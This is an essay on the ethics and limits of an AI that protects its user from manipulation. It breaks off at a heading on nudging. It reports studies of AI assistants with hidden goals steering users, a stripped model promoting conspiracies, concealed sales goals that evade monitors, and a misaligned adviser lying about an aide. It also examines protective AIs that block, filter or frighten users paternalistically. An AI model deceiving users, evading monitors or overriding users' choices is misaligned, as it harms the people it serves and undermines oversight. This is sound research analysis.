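# How far a protective AI may go in shielding its user from manipulation

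## The problem and the ideas it rests on

A protective AI is an AI system that acts for its user to reduce the influence of manipulators on that user. The manipulator may be a person, such as a fraudster on the phone, or another AI system, such as a shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor. The protective AI reads or hears what the manipulator tells the user, and when it suspects manipulation, it has to choose a response. It could keep quiet, warn the user, argue against the manipulator's claims, or withhold a message so that the user never sees it. Stronger responses generally leave the user less to judge and decide. A system that often decides what a person may hear also gains considerable influence over what that person believes.

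Research prototypes of such systems exist. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people talked through decisions, such as whom to hire and where to invest, with an AI assistant. When the assistant had a hidden goal, users made the decision it was steering them toward 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a second language model, the "warden", read the conversation and sent the user private advice, though it could not block anything. When the assistant was honest, users with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often on average. Much of that drop came from false positives, in which the warden intervened against an assistant that was not manipulative.

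A monitor that warns users about manipulation may change their choices without making them more aware of the manipulation. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a monitor that watched a chat for manipulative patterns and showed a short warning that the user could dismiss. The warnings cut the rate at which participants followed the steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, but these participants reported no greater awareness of manipulation than people who had no monitor. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest rise in awareness, so it does not prove that the warnings worked without one. Still, the result explains why Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such a monitor "a second layer of persuasion operating on the first" and worry about who controls it.

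A manipulator can lie, flatter and conceal its purpose, but a protective AI that respects its user has given up those methods. This challenges Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" that humans with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Much influence is harmless or welcome, so a protective AI needs a way to tell it from the harmful kind. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives the person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in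 ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They wrote these definitions for the output of generative AI, but the definitions fit human speakers just as well. They also apply to what the protective AI tells its user. Neither definition depends on whether the speaker means well, so a system that scares its user away from a fraud with invented statistics has manipulated that user, even if the result is good.

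The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists everyday forms of manipulation, including guilt trips, peer pressure, emotional blackmail and gaslighting. Gaslighting means making someone doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the manipulator's. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common, but a usable definition of manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim, misrepresenting facts or exploiting weaknesses in judgment. Manipulation differs from coercion, which uses threats or force to leave a person no acceptable alternative.

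In practice, speakers mix the two kinds of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. A protective AI therefore cannot simply sort speakers into honest and dishonest. It is also not a guard against every bad outcome. Honest reasons can lead people into harm when somebody lacks a crucial fact. For example, one person might persuade another to give a child a nutritious meal when neither knows about the child's allergy. The AI might well help in such a case, even though nobody has manipulated anyone.

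Deception is narrower than manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This does not require a false statement. A person can also deceive by staying silent or by saying something true that implies something untrue, so fact-checking a manipulator's statements may not reveal the deception. A protective AI can deceive without saying anything too, for example by deleting a friend's messages so that the user will think the friend never wrote.

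### Autonomy and paternalism

Autonomy is a person's ability and right to form their own beliefs and make their own choices for reasons they accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups the usual requirements for autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence includes rational thought and self-control. Authenticity requires that the desires and values a person acts on are in some sense their own, which many accounts take to mean that the person has reflected on them and endorses them. Autonomy is a reason for an AI to protect its user from manipulation, because manipulation undermines it, and also a reason to limit that protection, because too much protection can undermine it as well.

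A protective AI risks paternalism when it steps in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values. Withholding information that someone has a right to is a clear case of interference, so a message filter can be paternalistic even though it forces nobody to do anything. The consent condition matters a good deal here because interference that the person has agreed to is not paternalistic under this definition.

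Another useful distinction is between soft and hard paternalism. In the standard illustration, which comes from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody present can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go, while a hard paternalist may sometimes keep holding him back.

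The second distinction is between weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, as when someone who prefers safety to convenience leaves their seatbelt off. A strong paternalist will also interfere when the ends themselves seem mistaken, for instance when a motorcyclist rides without a helmet because they really do care more about the wind in their hair than about safety.

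### The range of interventions

Public health offers a precedent for ranking measures by how far they intrude. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* proposed an "intervention ladder" that runs from doing nothing, through providing information, changing defaults and using incentives, to restricting and finally eliminating choice. A protective AI's options can be ranked in a similar way.

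| Intervention | What the user still sees | What the user can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Every message, with no sign of the AI's suspicion | Everything, but without the AI's evidence |
| Warn | Every message, plus a notice that something may be wrong | Everything, including whether to ignore the notice |
| Explain | Every message, plus an account of the suspected tactic | Everything, including whether the account is right |
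| Argue back | Every message, next to the AI's case against it | Everything, after hearing the AI take a side |
| Prepare in advance | Every message, after a briefing on the tactics to expect | Everything, with some suspicion already in place |
| Delay | Every message, though some messages or actions must wait | Everything except the timing |
| Filter | Only what the AI lets through, and perhaps a folder with the rest | How to respond to what arrives, and whether to open the folder if there is one |
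| Block | At most a notice that the AI has stopped a contact or an action | Nothing about that contact or action, unless the user can lift the block |

The warden described above belongs with warnings, near the top of the table. The clearest example of explanation is the interface that Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* on 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. The interface highlights the suspect wording in a reply, names the tactic (such as flattery or false scarcity), and describes how the tactic may work on the reader and whose interest it may serve. People who had these explanations moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than people without them. But Smith and colleagues note that a user who learns of manipulation may still not know whether to push back, discount the advice or leave.

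The table ranks measures by how intrusive they are, which is a poor guide to how well they work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested a version of their warning that froze the conversation until the user typed a reply, in effect a short delay. Participants in that group followed the steered recommendations 63.0% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who could dismiss the warning. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the more intrusive version protected better. With seatbelts, however, the more intrusive measure did work better. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recounts that information campaigns had limited success and that use became nearly universal only once the law required it.

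The order is not strict. Preparation hides nothing from the user, and it comes after arguing back only because it affects how the user hears people who have not yet spoken, some of them honest. A filter that keeps blocked messages in a visible folder may bother a user less than an AI that argues all day. Even the mildest steps have some influence on the user. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts warnings as "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented that predictably alter behaviour without forbidding any option.

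*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) raises a deeper objection to ladders of this kind. It faults the Nuffield version for assuming that people have most autonomy when everyone leaves them alone, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can raise autonomy as well as lower it. The same objection applies to a protective AI. If a user is about to act on a lie, a warning gives them a fact they need to make their own choice, and saying nothing lets the liar control that choice. So although silence is the least intrusive option in the table, it may support the user's autonomy less than any other.

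### Two cases

In case A, someone phones the user, claims to work for the user's bank, says thieves are emptying the account, and asks for an urgent transfer to a "safe" one. The protective AI suspects the caller is a fraudster.

This case is easy because the user clearly wants to keep their money, and the transfer would defeat that goal. The caller's power depends on the user's false belief about who is calling, which the user can check by hanging up and ringing the number on their bank card. A weak paternalist can accept interference here because it concerns only the means to the user's goal, and a pause while the user checks is like the bridge example. The AI may still mistake a genuine call from the bank for a fraud. The question is also harder when a user has heard all the facts and still insists on paying.

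In case B, an online friend spends months drawing the user towards a political or religious movement. The friend is attentive, sends articles, remembers birthdays, and occasionally suggests that the user's older friends don't really understand them. By autumn the user has new convictions and gives the movement money and most weekends. None of the messages has to contain a lie, and there is no moment comparable to the transfer. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow AI systems to persuade in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps, and a patient person can presumably do the same. A monitor that checks messages one at a time may flag nothing.

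In case A, the AI can compare the caller's request with what the user wants. In case B, the friend is changing what the user wants, which is a bigger problem than the slowness of the change. The user in January would have been dismayed by the result, but by September the user endorses it, perhaps wholeheartedly. Asking the user does not settle which of the two the AI should serve because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of autonomy, a manipulated person's considered judgments about themselves may be as tainted as their ordinary decisions. But siding with the user as they were in January treats every change of mind as damage, even though people do convert after long conversations with friends, for reasons they can defend.

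Some philosophers respond that a person's autonomy depends on how they came to hold their values. This suggests that a protective AI should look at how the friend influenced the user rather than at the values the user ended up with. Part of case B then becomes case A. If the friend lied about their identity or about who funds the movement, the user is mistaken about the facts, and the AI can correct the mistake. The change in the user's values remains after the correction, and interfering with that change is strong paternalism.

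Even honest argument may be inappropriate. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) discusses "transformative choices", such as becoming a parent, which teach people things they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. It cites an argument by Akhlaghi that rational persuasion about such a choice can respect someone as a reasoner and still fail to respect their right to learn, through the choice, who they will become. Joining a movement is plausibly a transformative choice. If Akhlaghi is right, a protective AI that argued fairly and accurately against joining might still wrong its user. The same objection applies to the friend encouraging the user to join, but that hardly justifies the AI in arguing against it.

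One answer is that the AI should serve the user's best interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) similarly proposes that conversational agents should be fiduciaries, which owe their users the kind of loyalty that a trustee owes a beneficiary. It concedes that such an agent may sometimes act against the user's expressed wishes, but replies that a fiduciary is an adviser and has no moral authority over the person it advises. The fiduciary standard works well enough in case A, where the user's interests and wishes agree once the user knows who is calling. It gives much less guidance in case B, where the user's interests are in dispute.

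The first question is where protection itself becomes manipulation, given that the protective AI also selects what the user notices, and when. The second is whether advance consent, meaning permission a user gives now for later interventions, still settles the matter if the user later objects. For example, the user might have told the AI in January, before the friend wrote, what it may do in a case like this, and then told it to stop in September.

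## Why a manipulator has options that a protective AI lacks

Both questions would be less pressing if honest protection always worked as well as dishonest attack, because the protective AI could then keep to facts and sound reasons without leaving its user worse defended. AI safety researchers have argued over whether the honest side can keep up, though mostly about conflicts much larger than one between a user and a fraudster.

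### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Christiano, imagines a world in which unaligned AI, whose goals humans do not share, controls 1% of all resources and humans control the rest. Humans might then hope to decide how 99% of the future's resources get used. Christiano takes an argument for this from Jessica Taylor. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI.

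The argument works only if the groups can match whatever the AI does. Under the strategy-stealing assumption they can, because a similarly sized group of humans always has an analogous strategy that gains it about as much influence. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts.

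Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and three of them bear on manipulation. He calls the fifth "persuasion as fragility". If an AI aims at whatever its user wants, a manipulator can redirect it by changing what the user wants, without having to defeat the AI. In case B, the friend who has won over the user by September has also redirected any protective AI that takes its orders from the user in September (whether it should do so is a separate dispute). People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano doubts that they would accept the drawbacks.

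The sixth, "asymmetric persuasion", is the possibility that persuasion favours one side. Copying a persuader's methods helps little if those methods suit the persuader's ends better than one's own.

Christiano's eleventh point is that people care about how they gain influence as well as how much they gain, so an agent without such scruples could gain more influence. If the scruples are strong, he thinks the assumption probably fails unless the majority can agree to suppress anyone unscrupulous. A majority can do this without copying the minority's methods, just as police can stop a swindler without swindling anyone. But a single user with a single protective AI is not a majority, so this remedy depends on laws and institutions outside the conversation.

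The strategy-stealing assumption is harder to apply to one user's beliefs than to money or factories. If an unaligned AI gets rich by trading, humans can trade too without making anyone on their side worse off. But when the contest is over what the user believes, copying the manipulator's strategy means manipulating the user. If the manipulator works by frightening the user, for example, a protective AI that copies it has to frighten the user too.

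### Four sources of disadvantage

A protective AI's disadvantage against a manipulator has at least four sources: the means each side allows itself, the goal each side has, the consequences of mistakes, and the need to keep the user's trust. A protective AI that stopped caring about its user's autonomy would therefore escape only part of the disadvantage.

A manipulator is free to lie, flatter, frighten and conceal. Of the manipulator's advantages, this one comes most directly from the protective AI's respect for autonomy, since a protector without that respect could do the same. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that help show how much the freedom to lie is worth. In them, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that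 argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as persuasive as the stripped one in both directions. When the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief when it argued for the theories fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while the decrease when it argued against them stayed at about 11 points.

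So the side that was usually right was almost as persuasive without lies. This helps the protective AI in case A, where the user is simply wrong about who is calling. But some of the drop occurred because the model, when confined to accurate claims, sometimes refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. A manipulator can also use flattery or fear, and the experiments did not measure what these would have added. In case B, there may be no false claim to refute.

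A fraudster needs only one transfer to succeed, so the protective AI has to prevent every one. Suppose it stops 99% of attempts, and that attempts are independent. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a manipulator who learns from failures will do better than this.

A manipulator can also learn more easily from its results. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. A fraudster knows by the end of the call whether the script worked, but a protective AI that talks its user out of joining a movement may never find out whether joining would have been a mistake.

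Even a protective AI that had no respect for its user's autonomy would have to stop every attempt at manipulation. It could reduce the number of attempts by cutting the user off from other people, but respect for autonomy rules out most of that isolation.

A manipulator usually loses very little when a message fails and can write to someone else, but a protective AI that flags an honest message harms its own user. Suppose one message in a hundred is manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of manipulative messages but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 messages, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. False positives also hurt users in the warden experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues.

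Most of this harm would remain even if we gave no weight to autonomy. Someone who misses a genuine call from the bank, for example, may lose money. Respect for autonomy adds a further objection, which is that the AI interfered with a conversation that was the user's own business.

A manipulator may need the user's trust only briefly, and can come back under another name after losing it. A protective AI needs the user to keep listening, often while telling them things they would rather not hear. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the AI that promoted their conspiracy theory as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, than the AI that argued against it. The researchers suggest this was because people had picked theories they half believed, so the AI arguing against had to challenge their judgment while the other affirmed it. A protective AI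 will often have to challenge the user's judgment too.

Better technology may not remove this difficulty. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI takes over more research, building good truth-finding tools will become easy, but getting people to trust the right ones will remain one of the hard parts. A protective AI needs trust partly because it respects the user's autonomy, which leaves the user free to ignore it or switch it off. But an AI that can only give advice would need trust even if it didn't respect autonomy.

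### The parity argument

In a 2021 exchange with Wei Dai, who also writes on AI safety, Christiano gave a reason to think a defender can keep up with a manipulator. Suppose the manipulator chooses a message because an AI predicts it will lead the user to a conclusion for reasons the user would not endorse. A defender with an equally capable AI can read the message, make the same prediction and become suspicious. On this view, recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. The argument is clearest when the manipulator generates many messages and sends the one that scores best, since the defender can score that message too.

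Christiano supports this with a simple model. The AI cares about X, the judgment its user would reach after ideal reflection, but cannot observe it. The AI observes X′, the judgment the user actually reaches while talking to other people, and combines this with everything else it knows to form X″, its best guess at X. The manipulator sends a message meant to distort X′ and, through it, X″. If the AI knows everything the manipulator knows, the manipulator cannot push X″ in a direction the manipulator can predict, because the AI can predict the same push and correct for it. For example, if the friend's flattery reliably adds ten points to the user's opinion of the movement, whatever the movement's merits, the AI subtracts ten points.

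But this protects only the AI's estimate. The user's opinion of the movement is still ten points higher. To protect the user, the AI must either persuade them that flattery has swayed them or act on its own estimate instead of the user's stated opinion. A manipulator who finds a message that works can send it, while a protective AI that has worked out the same thing still has to find a response it is allowed to make. Being as good as the manipulator at detecting what works doesn't give the AI more responses to choose from.

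The premise that both sides can predict a message's effect is also doubtful, at least for the models researchers have tested. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with a chatbot, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive, and rated a relevant belief before and after. Four language models then read the conversations and predicted how far each person's rating had moved. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at only 0.38 to 0.46 and were typically off by around 20 points on a 100-point scale. Most existing measures of manipulative language did not track belief change. The models were GPT-4o and others of roughly its generation, so current ones may well predict better.

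Difficulty predicting how people will respond to a message handicaps a manipulator less than it handicaps a protective AI. A manipulator who can try a message on a thousand people can count the replies instead of predicting its effect.

Christiano himself identified a subtler problem. Suppose the manipulator's AI drafts several things that a person might naturally say and always sends the one that moves the user furthest. Each message is one that an honest friend could have written. The defender sees only what arrives and never sees the drafts that the manipulator discarded, so it cannot easily tell whether the messages lean one way because someone selected them or because the reasons lean that way. Christiano expected a defender to notice the pattern after a while. He thought the difficulty would persist only where the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the user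 and the AI do not. That is a large exception for moral, political and religious questions, and Dai's own example was an ordinary-seeming conversation about what one ought to do, tuned to convert the listener. (Dai also feared that filters built to catch such conversations would come to steer what people can conclude together.)

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the kind of assistant that a company puts on its website. For each of 540 everyday decisions, the researchers recorded which of two options a model recommended when it had no sales goal, then told it to promote the other one. In one case, a customer who said that money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. With the goal, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.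 The researchers could tell that the goal had changed the advice because they had both versions, whereas the customer, or a protective AI reading the same conversation, has only one.

Detectors that saw only the conversation were fairly good at telling whether a sales push exploited something the customer had disclosed, such as distress or money trouble. The best trained detector was 79% accurate when it read only the assistant's reply and 83% accurate when it also read the customer's message. Language models without special training averaged at most 62%. Detectors were much worse at telling whether a push came from a hidden goal once the assistant was told to sound neutral. On a measure where 50% is chance, they scored 61% on the model families they had trained on and 53% on new ones. They scored 48% when the assistant hid its goal by giving only plain facts.

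These figures do not refute the parity argument, since the detectors were small and had trained only on assistants that pursued their goals openly. Training on several styles of concealment raised the 53% figure to 84%. But the defender needed examples to learn from, and a manipulator can switch to a style for which nobody has collected examples yet.

A manipulator that sticks to true statements is even harder to catch, and it may still succeed. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that detectors that did well on other collections of deceptive text performed near chance when the deceptive texts were no less factually accurate than the honest ones. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, the conspiracy-promoting AI that Costello and colleagues tested still raised belief in the conspiracy by about 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. It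 could select suggestive facts and leave out their context.

### How far skill alone can carry a persuader

The parity argument assumes an equally capable AI on each side, but many people's defenders are human, such as a daughter, a bank clerk or an old friend. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how such people might fare against a persuasive AI. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information.

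| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About three hours of live practice in the tournament | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues, with about eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |
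| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
| The same 43, against an AI held to human speed and message length | As above | 0.0 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

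In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

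These results are more encouraging for a protective AI than they look. The persuasive AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of checkable claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 when unconstrained and 12 when held to human speed. It did not win by threats or flattery. A protective AI can produce claims just as fast, so it can use the same strategy. A human friend can't produce them that fast, which is a reason to want a protective AI.

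Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making things up. A manipulator can therefore use any claim that helps its case, true or not, while a protective AI has to check its own claims and answer the manipulator's. The experiments did not test two AIs arguing in front of the same person, so they don't show how much this difference would matter. A user who hears many claims in quick succession from both sides might also give up on judging either, and a protective AI that wins by making more claims has not obviously helped its user to think.

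### Advantages that only the defender has

The protective AI also has some options that the manipulator lacks, which the comparison so far has left out.

Honesty gives a protective AI one advantage, because a lie can backfire once it is exposed. After the first of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This reversal is striking, although a real victim may not hear a correction immediately, or without a competing source, as the participants did. An honest AI doesn't run this risk and can invite the user to check everything it has told them.

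Concealment has a price too. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, openly available models promoted the company's option in 54.1% of replies when they had a plain sales goal, and in only 26.2% when they also had to hide it. An assistant that must pass for a neutral adviser cannot push very hard. (It can still push where it hurts, since the targeting of customers short of money continued at about the same rate.)

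A protective AI can also draw on the user's cooperation. The fraudster in case A has to keep the user on the line and away from anyone who might spot the fraud, whereas the AI can ask the user what the caller wanted, whether the call was expected and what the user was planning to do with the money. Such context can determine whether a message is manipulative. When Jiang and colleagues reversed the customer's disclosure, so that tight finances became ample ones, some identical replies changed from exploitative to harmless or the other way round. On those replies, a detector that could not see the customer's message did no better than chance, while one that could was right 96.1% of the time. A user who wants protection can also agree on precautions with the AI beforehand, an arrangement that no manipulator can openly ask for.

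The effect of long acquaintance is harder to assess. A protective AI that has worked for someone for years knows how they normally make decisions and can notice when that changes. It may also be more persuasive than a stranger. All the persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were strangers to the participants, and the researchers caution that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Their follow-up survey suggests that the effect of a single conversation with a stranger fades. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A manipulator who wants to change someone's attitudes lastingly therefore has to keep coming back, and the protective AI is there the whole time.

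But the friend in case B keeps coming back, and by autumn is no longer a stranger. Acquaintance with the user gives the defender an advantage only if the manipulator has not had time to gain it too. A 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a politician whose AI adviser has been right about one surprising thing after another. When the adviser falsely reports that a longtime aide is disloyal, the politician has no special reason to doubt it. The adviser earned that trust by being useful, which is also how a protective AI earns trust.

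## When protecting someone becomes manipulating them

A protective AI that has earned its user's trust could misuse it for the user's own good. Suppose that in case A, while the caller is still on the line, the AI plays the user a recording of a pensioner tearfully describing how she lost her savings to the same trick. Her story is true. The user gets scared, hangs up and leaves the money where it is.

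In ordinary speech, the AI may have manipulated its user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists heightening a person's fear to change their mind among the everyday tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation. Whether the recording counts as manipulation depends on which philosopher's definition is used, and the differences between the definitions show what a protective AI has to watch for.

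### What makes an influence manipulative

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mean influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On this view, the recording would be manipulation if the AI had secretly picked it out of hundreds because the user grew up poor and dreads being poor again, but not if the user can tell that the AI is trying to scare them off the phone.

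Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that people often manipulate each other openly. He takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. All weekend he tells her how frightened her parents will be if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She can see what he is doing. The father also believes he is protecting her, which makes him a fair model of an overbearing protective AI.

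Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through him, then on this account no manipulation has taken place. By the same reasoning, an AI that chose recordings by studying its users' fears would manipulate the trusting users and not the suspicious ones, although it treated them all alike.

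Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. On this definition, manipulation does not require secrecy and is a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising tries to bypass deliberation altogether, while a slanted description only biases it. In one of his examples, officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change some habit. The warning is accurate, but if the risk is 1 in 100,000, it will rise only to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein considers the alarming wording mildly manipulative but thinks it might be justified if it saves a number of lives.

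On Sunstein's account, whether the recording manipulates the user depends on how it affects their thinking. If it helps the user understand how the trick works, it has engaged their judgment. Sunstein makes the same allowance for graphic warnings on cigarette packets, if they improve smokers' understanding. If the user simply panics, the AI has manipulated them, though the shortage of time might excuse it.

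The weak point is the word "sufficiently", which Klenk says relies on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate. Klenk also objects that many innocent influences do not aim at deliberation at all. For example, shouting "Stop!" at a pedestrian about to step in front of a bus engages very little reflection, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) explains manipulation as an attempt to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator regards as not ideal for them. Whether the recording is manipulative therefore depends on whether the fear it causes fits the danger as the AI sees it. If the AI is almost certain that the caller is a fraudster, the user ought to be afraid, and playing the recording is not manipulative. If the AI puts the chance of fraud at 30% but makes the user as afraid as they should be if fraud were certain,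 it is manipulating them, even if the caller does turn out to be a fraudster.

This gives the AI a clear rule for warnings, which is not to sound more certain than it is. But Noggle judges influence against the manipulator's own opinion, so an AI that sincerely overestimates every danger could terrify its user daily without counting as manipulative. By the same standard, the father in Barnhill's example is not manipulating his daughter, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty.

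Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates another person if they use a method to get them to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals to them any reasons there are for it. A manipulator may still care a great deal about whether the target has good reasons. Parents, for example, often know that a small child has good reason to put on a coat, but use whatever method works to get it on. Klenk does not think manipulation is always wrong, and suspects that it is often permissible with young children.

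Two protective AIs could therefore play the same recording to the same user, and only one might be manipulating. Suppose one AI chose the recording because it shows what happens after a transfer to a "safe" account. The other chose it because it made the most people hang up in tests, and would have played a barking dog if that had worked better. On Klenk's account, only the second AI is manipulating the user, because it chose the recording without regard to whether it showed the user a good reason to hang up.

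If a developer rewards a protective AI for reducing transfers to fraudsters but gives no weight to what users understand, the AI is careless in Klenk's sense from the start. Its warnings might well resemble those that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested, which changed people's choices without measurably raising their awareness of manipulation. Klenk's account is the most useful of the four for designers because it concerns how the AI selects its methods, which developers can control. Designers also need Noggle's rule about certainty, because an AI that cares about giving reasons may still overstate them.

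### Why good intentions are not a defence

Open interference raises a different objection. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. He allowed people to reason with someone, persuade them or plead with them, but not to compel them. Mill had governments and public opinion in mind, and a protective AI that the user can uninstall has less power than either. But an AI that controls the user's bank transfers and incoming calls is closer to what worried him.

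In Mill's example of the unsafe bridge, a bystander may seize a man who is about to cross because the bridge is known to be unsafe, there is no time to warn him, and he does not want to fall into the river. Where there is only a risk of harm, Mill thought the man should be warned and then left to decide for himself, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. That last exception fits case A, since the caller uses urgency to produce that state. It is also easy to abuse, because a protector can always decide that a user who disagrees is too excited to think.

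The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed soft paternalism along these lines in *Harm to Self* (1986). For him, intervention depended on whether the person's conduct was substantially involuntary. He doubted that soft paternalism was really paternalism, since a choice made in ignorance or confusion is hardly the person's own. The transfer in case A is involuntary because the user is mistaken about who is calling. The convert in case B knows what they are doing, unless the friend has lied about something important.

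The definition of paternalism given at the start is the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's, and it makes good intentions one of the conditions. If a bank blocks a payment only to cut its own losses, it is not acting paternalistically, whereas a bank that imposes the same block for the customer's sake is. A protective AI therefore cannot answer a charge of paternalism by pointing out that it meant well. (Whether the user's consent answers the charge is a separate matter.)

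Meaning well does not rule out manipulation. Barnhill defines manipulation partly by its tendency to work against the target's interests, but Sunstein replies that a salesman may manipulate someone into buying a car they go on to enjoy. Klenk (2025) warns in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that AI systems may use manipulation to steer people towards better health or learning.

Good results might still excuse the manipulation. Posner (2016), in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, argues that when a government manipulates people for the public good, we should judge the manipulation by its effects on their welfare. He points out that the law offers no remedy for a fraud that harms nobody, and says it should treat manipulation the same way. Sunstein agrees that, on welfare grounds, a manipulator who was entirely benevolent and never made mistakes would be welcome. But he thinks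 real manipulators seldom know enough about a person's situation, tastes and values, and he asks why anyone who cares about the person's interests would not simply try to persuade them.

Sunstein's argument from ignorance, which he takes from Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, is weaker in case A than in case B. In case A, a protective AI may well know more than its user about telephone fraud, and it can guess that the user wants to keep their savings without relying on a theory of the good life. In case B, the user has far more evidence than the AI about whether their life has gone better since they joined the movement.

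Paternalism and manipulation can occur separately. An AI that openly blocks a transfer, explains why and ignores the user's protests is paternalistic but not manipulative, because the user knows what happened and who is responsible. An AI that gives a slanted warning is manipulative even though it leaves every option open. A developer who worried only about paternalism might therefore replace blocks with warnings worded so cleverly that hardly anyone ignores them, and believe this gave users more autonomy.

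### Nudging

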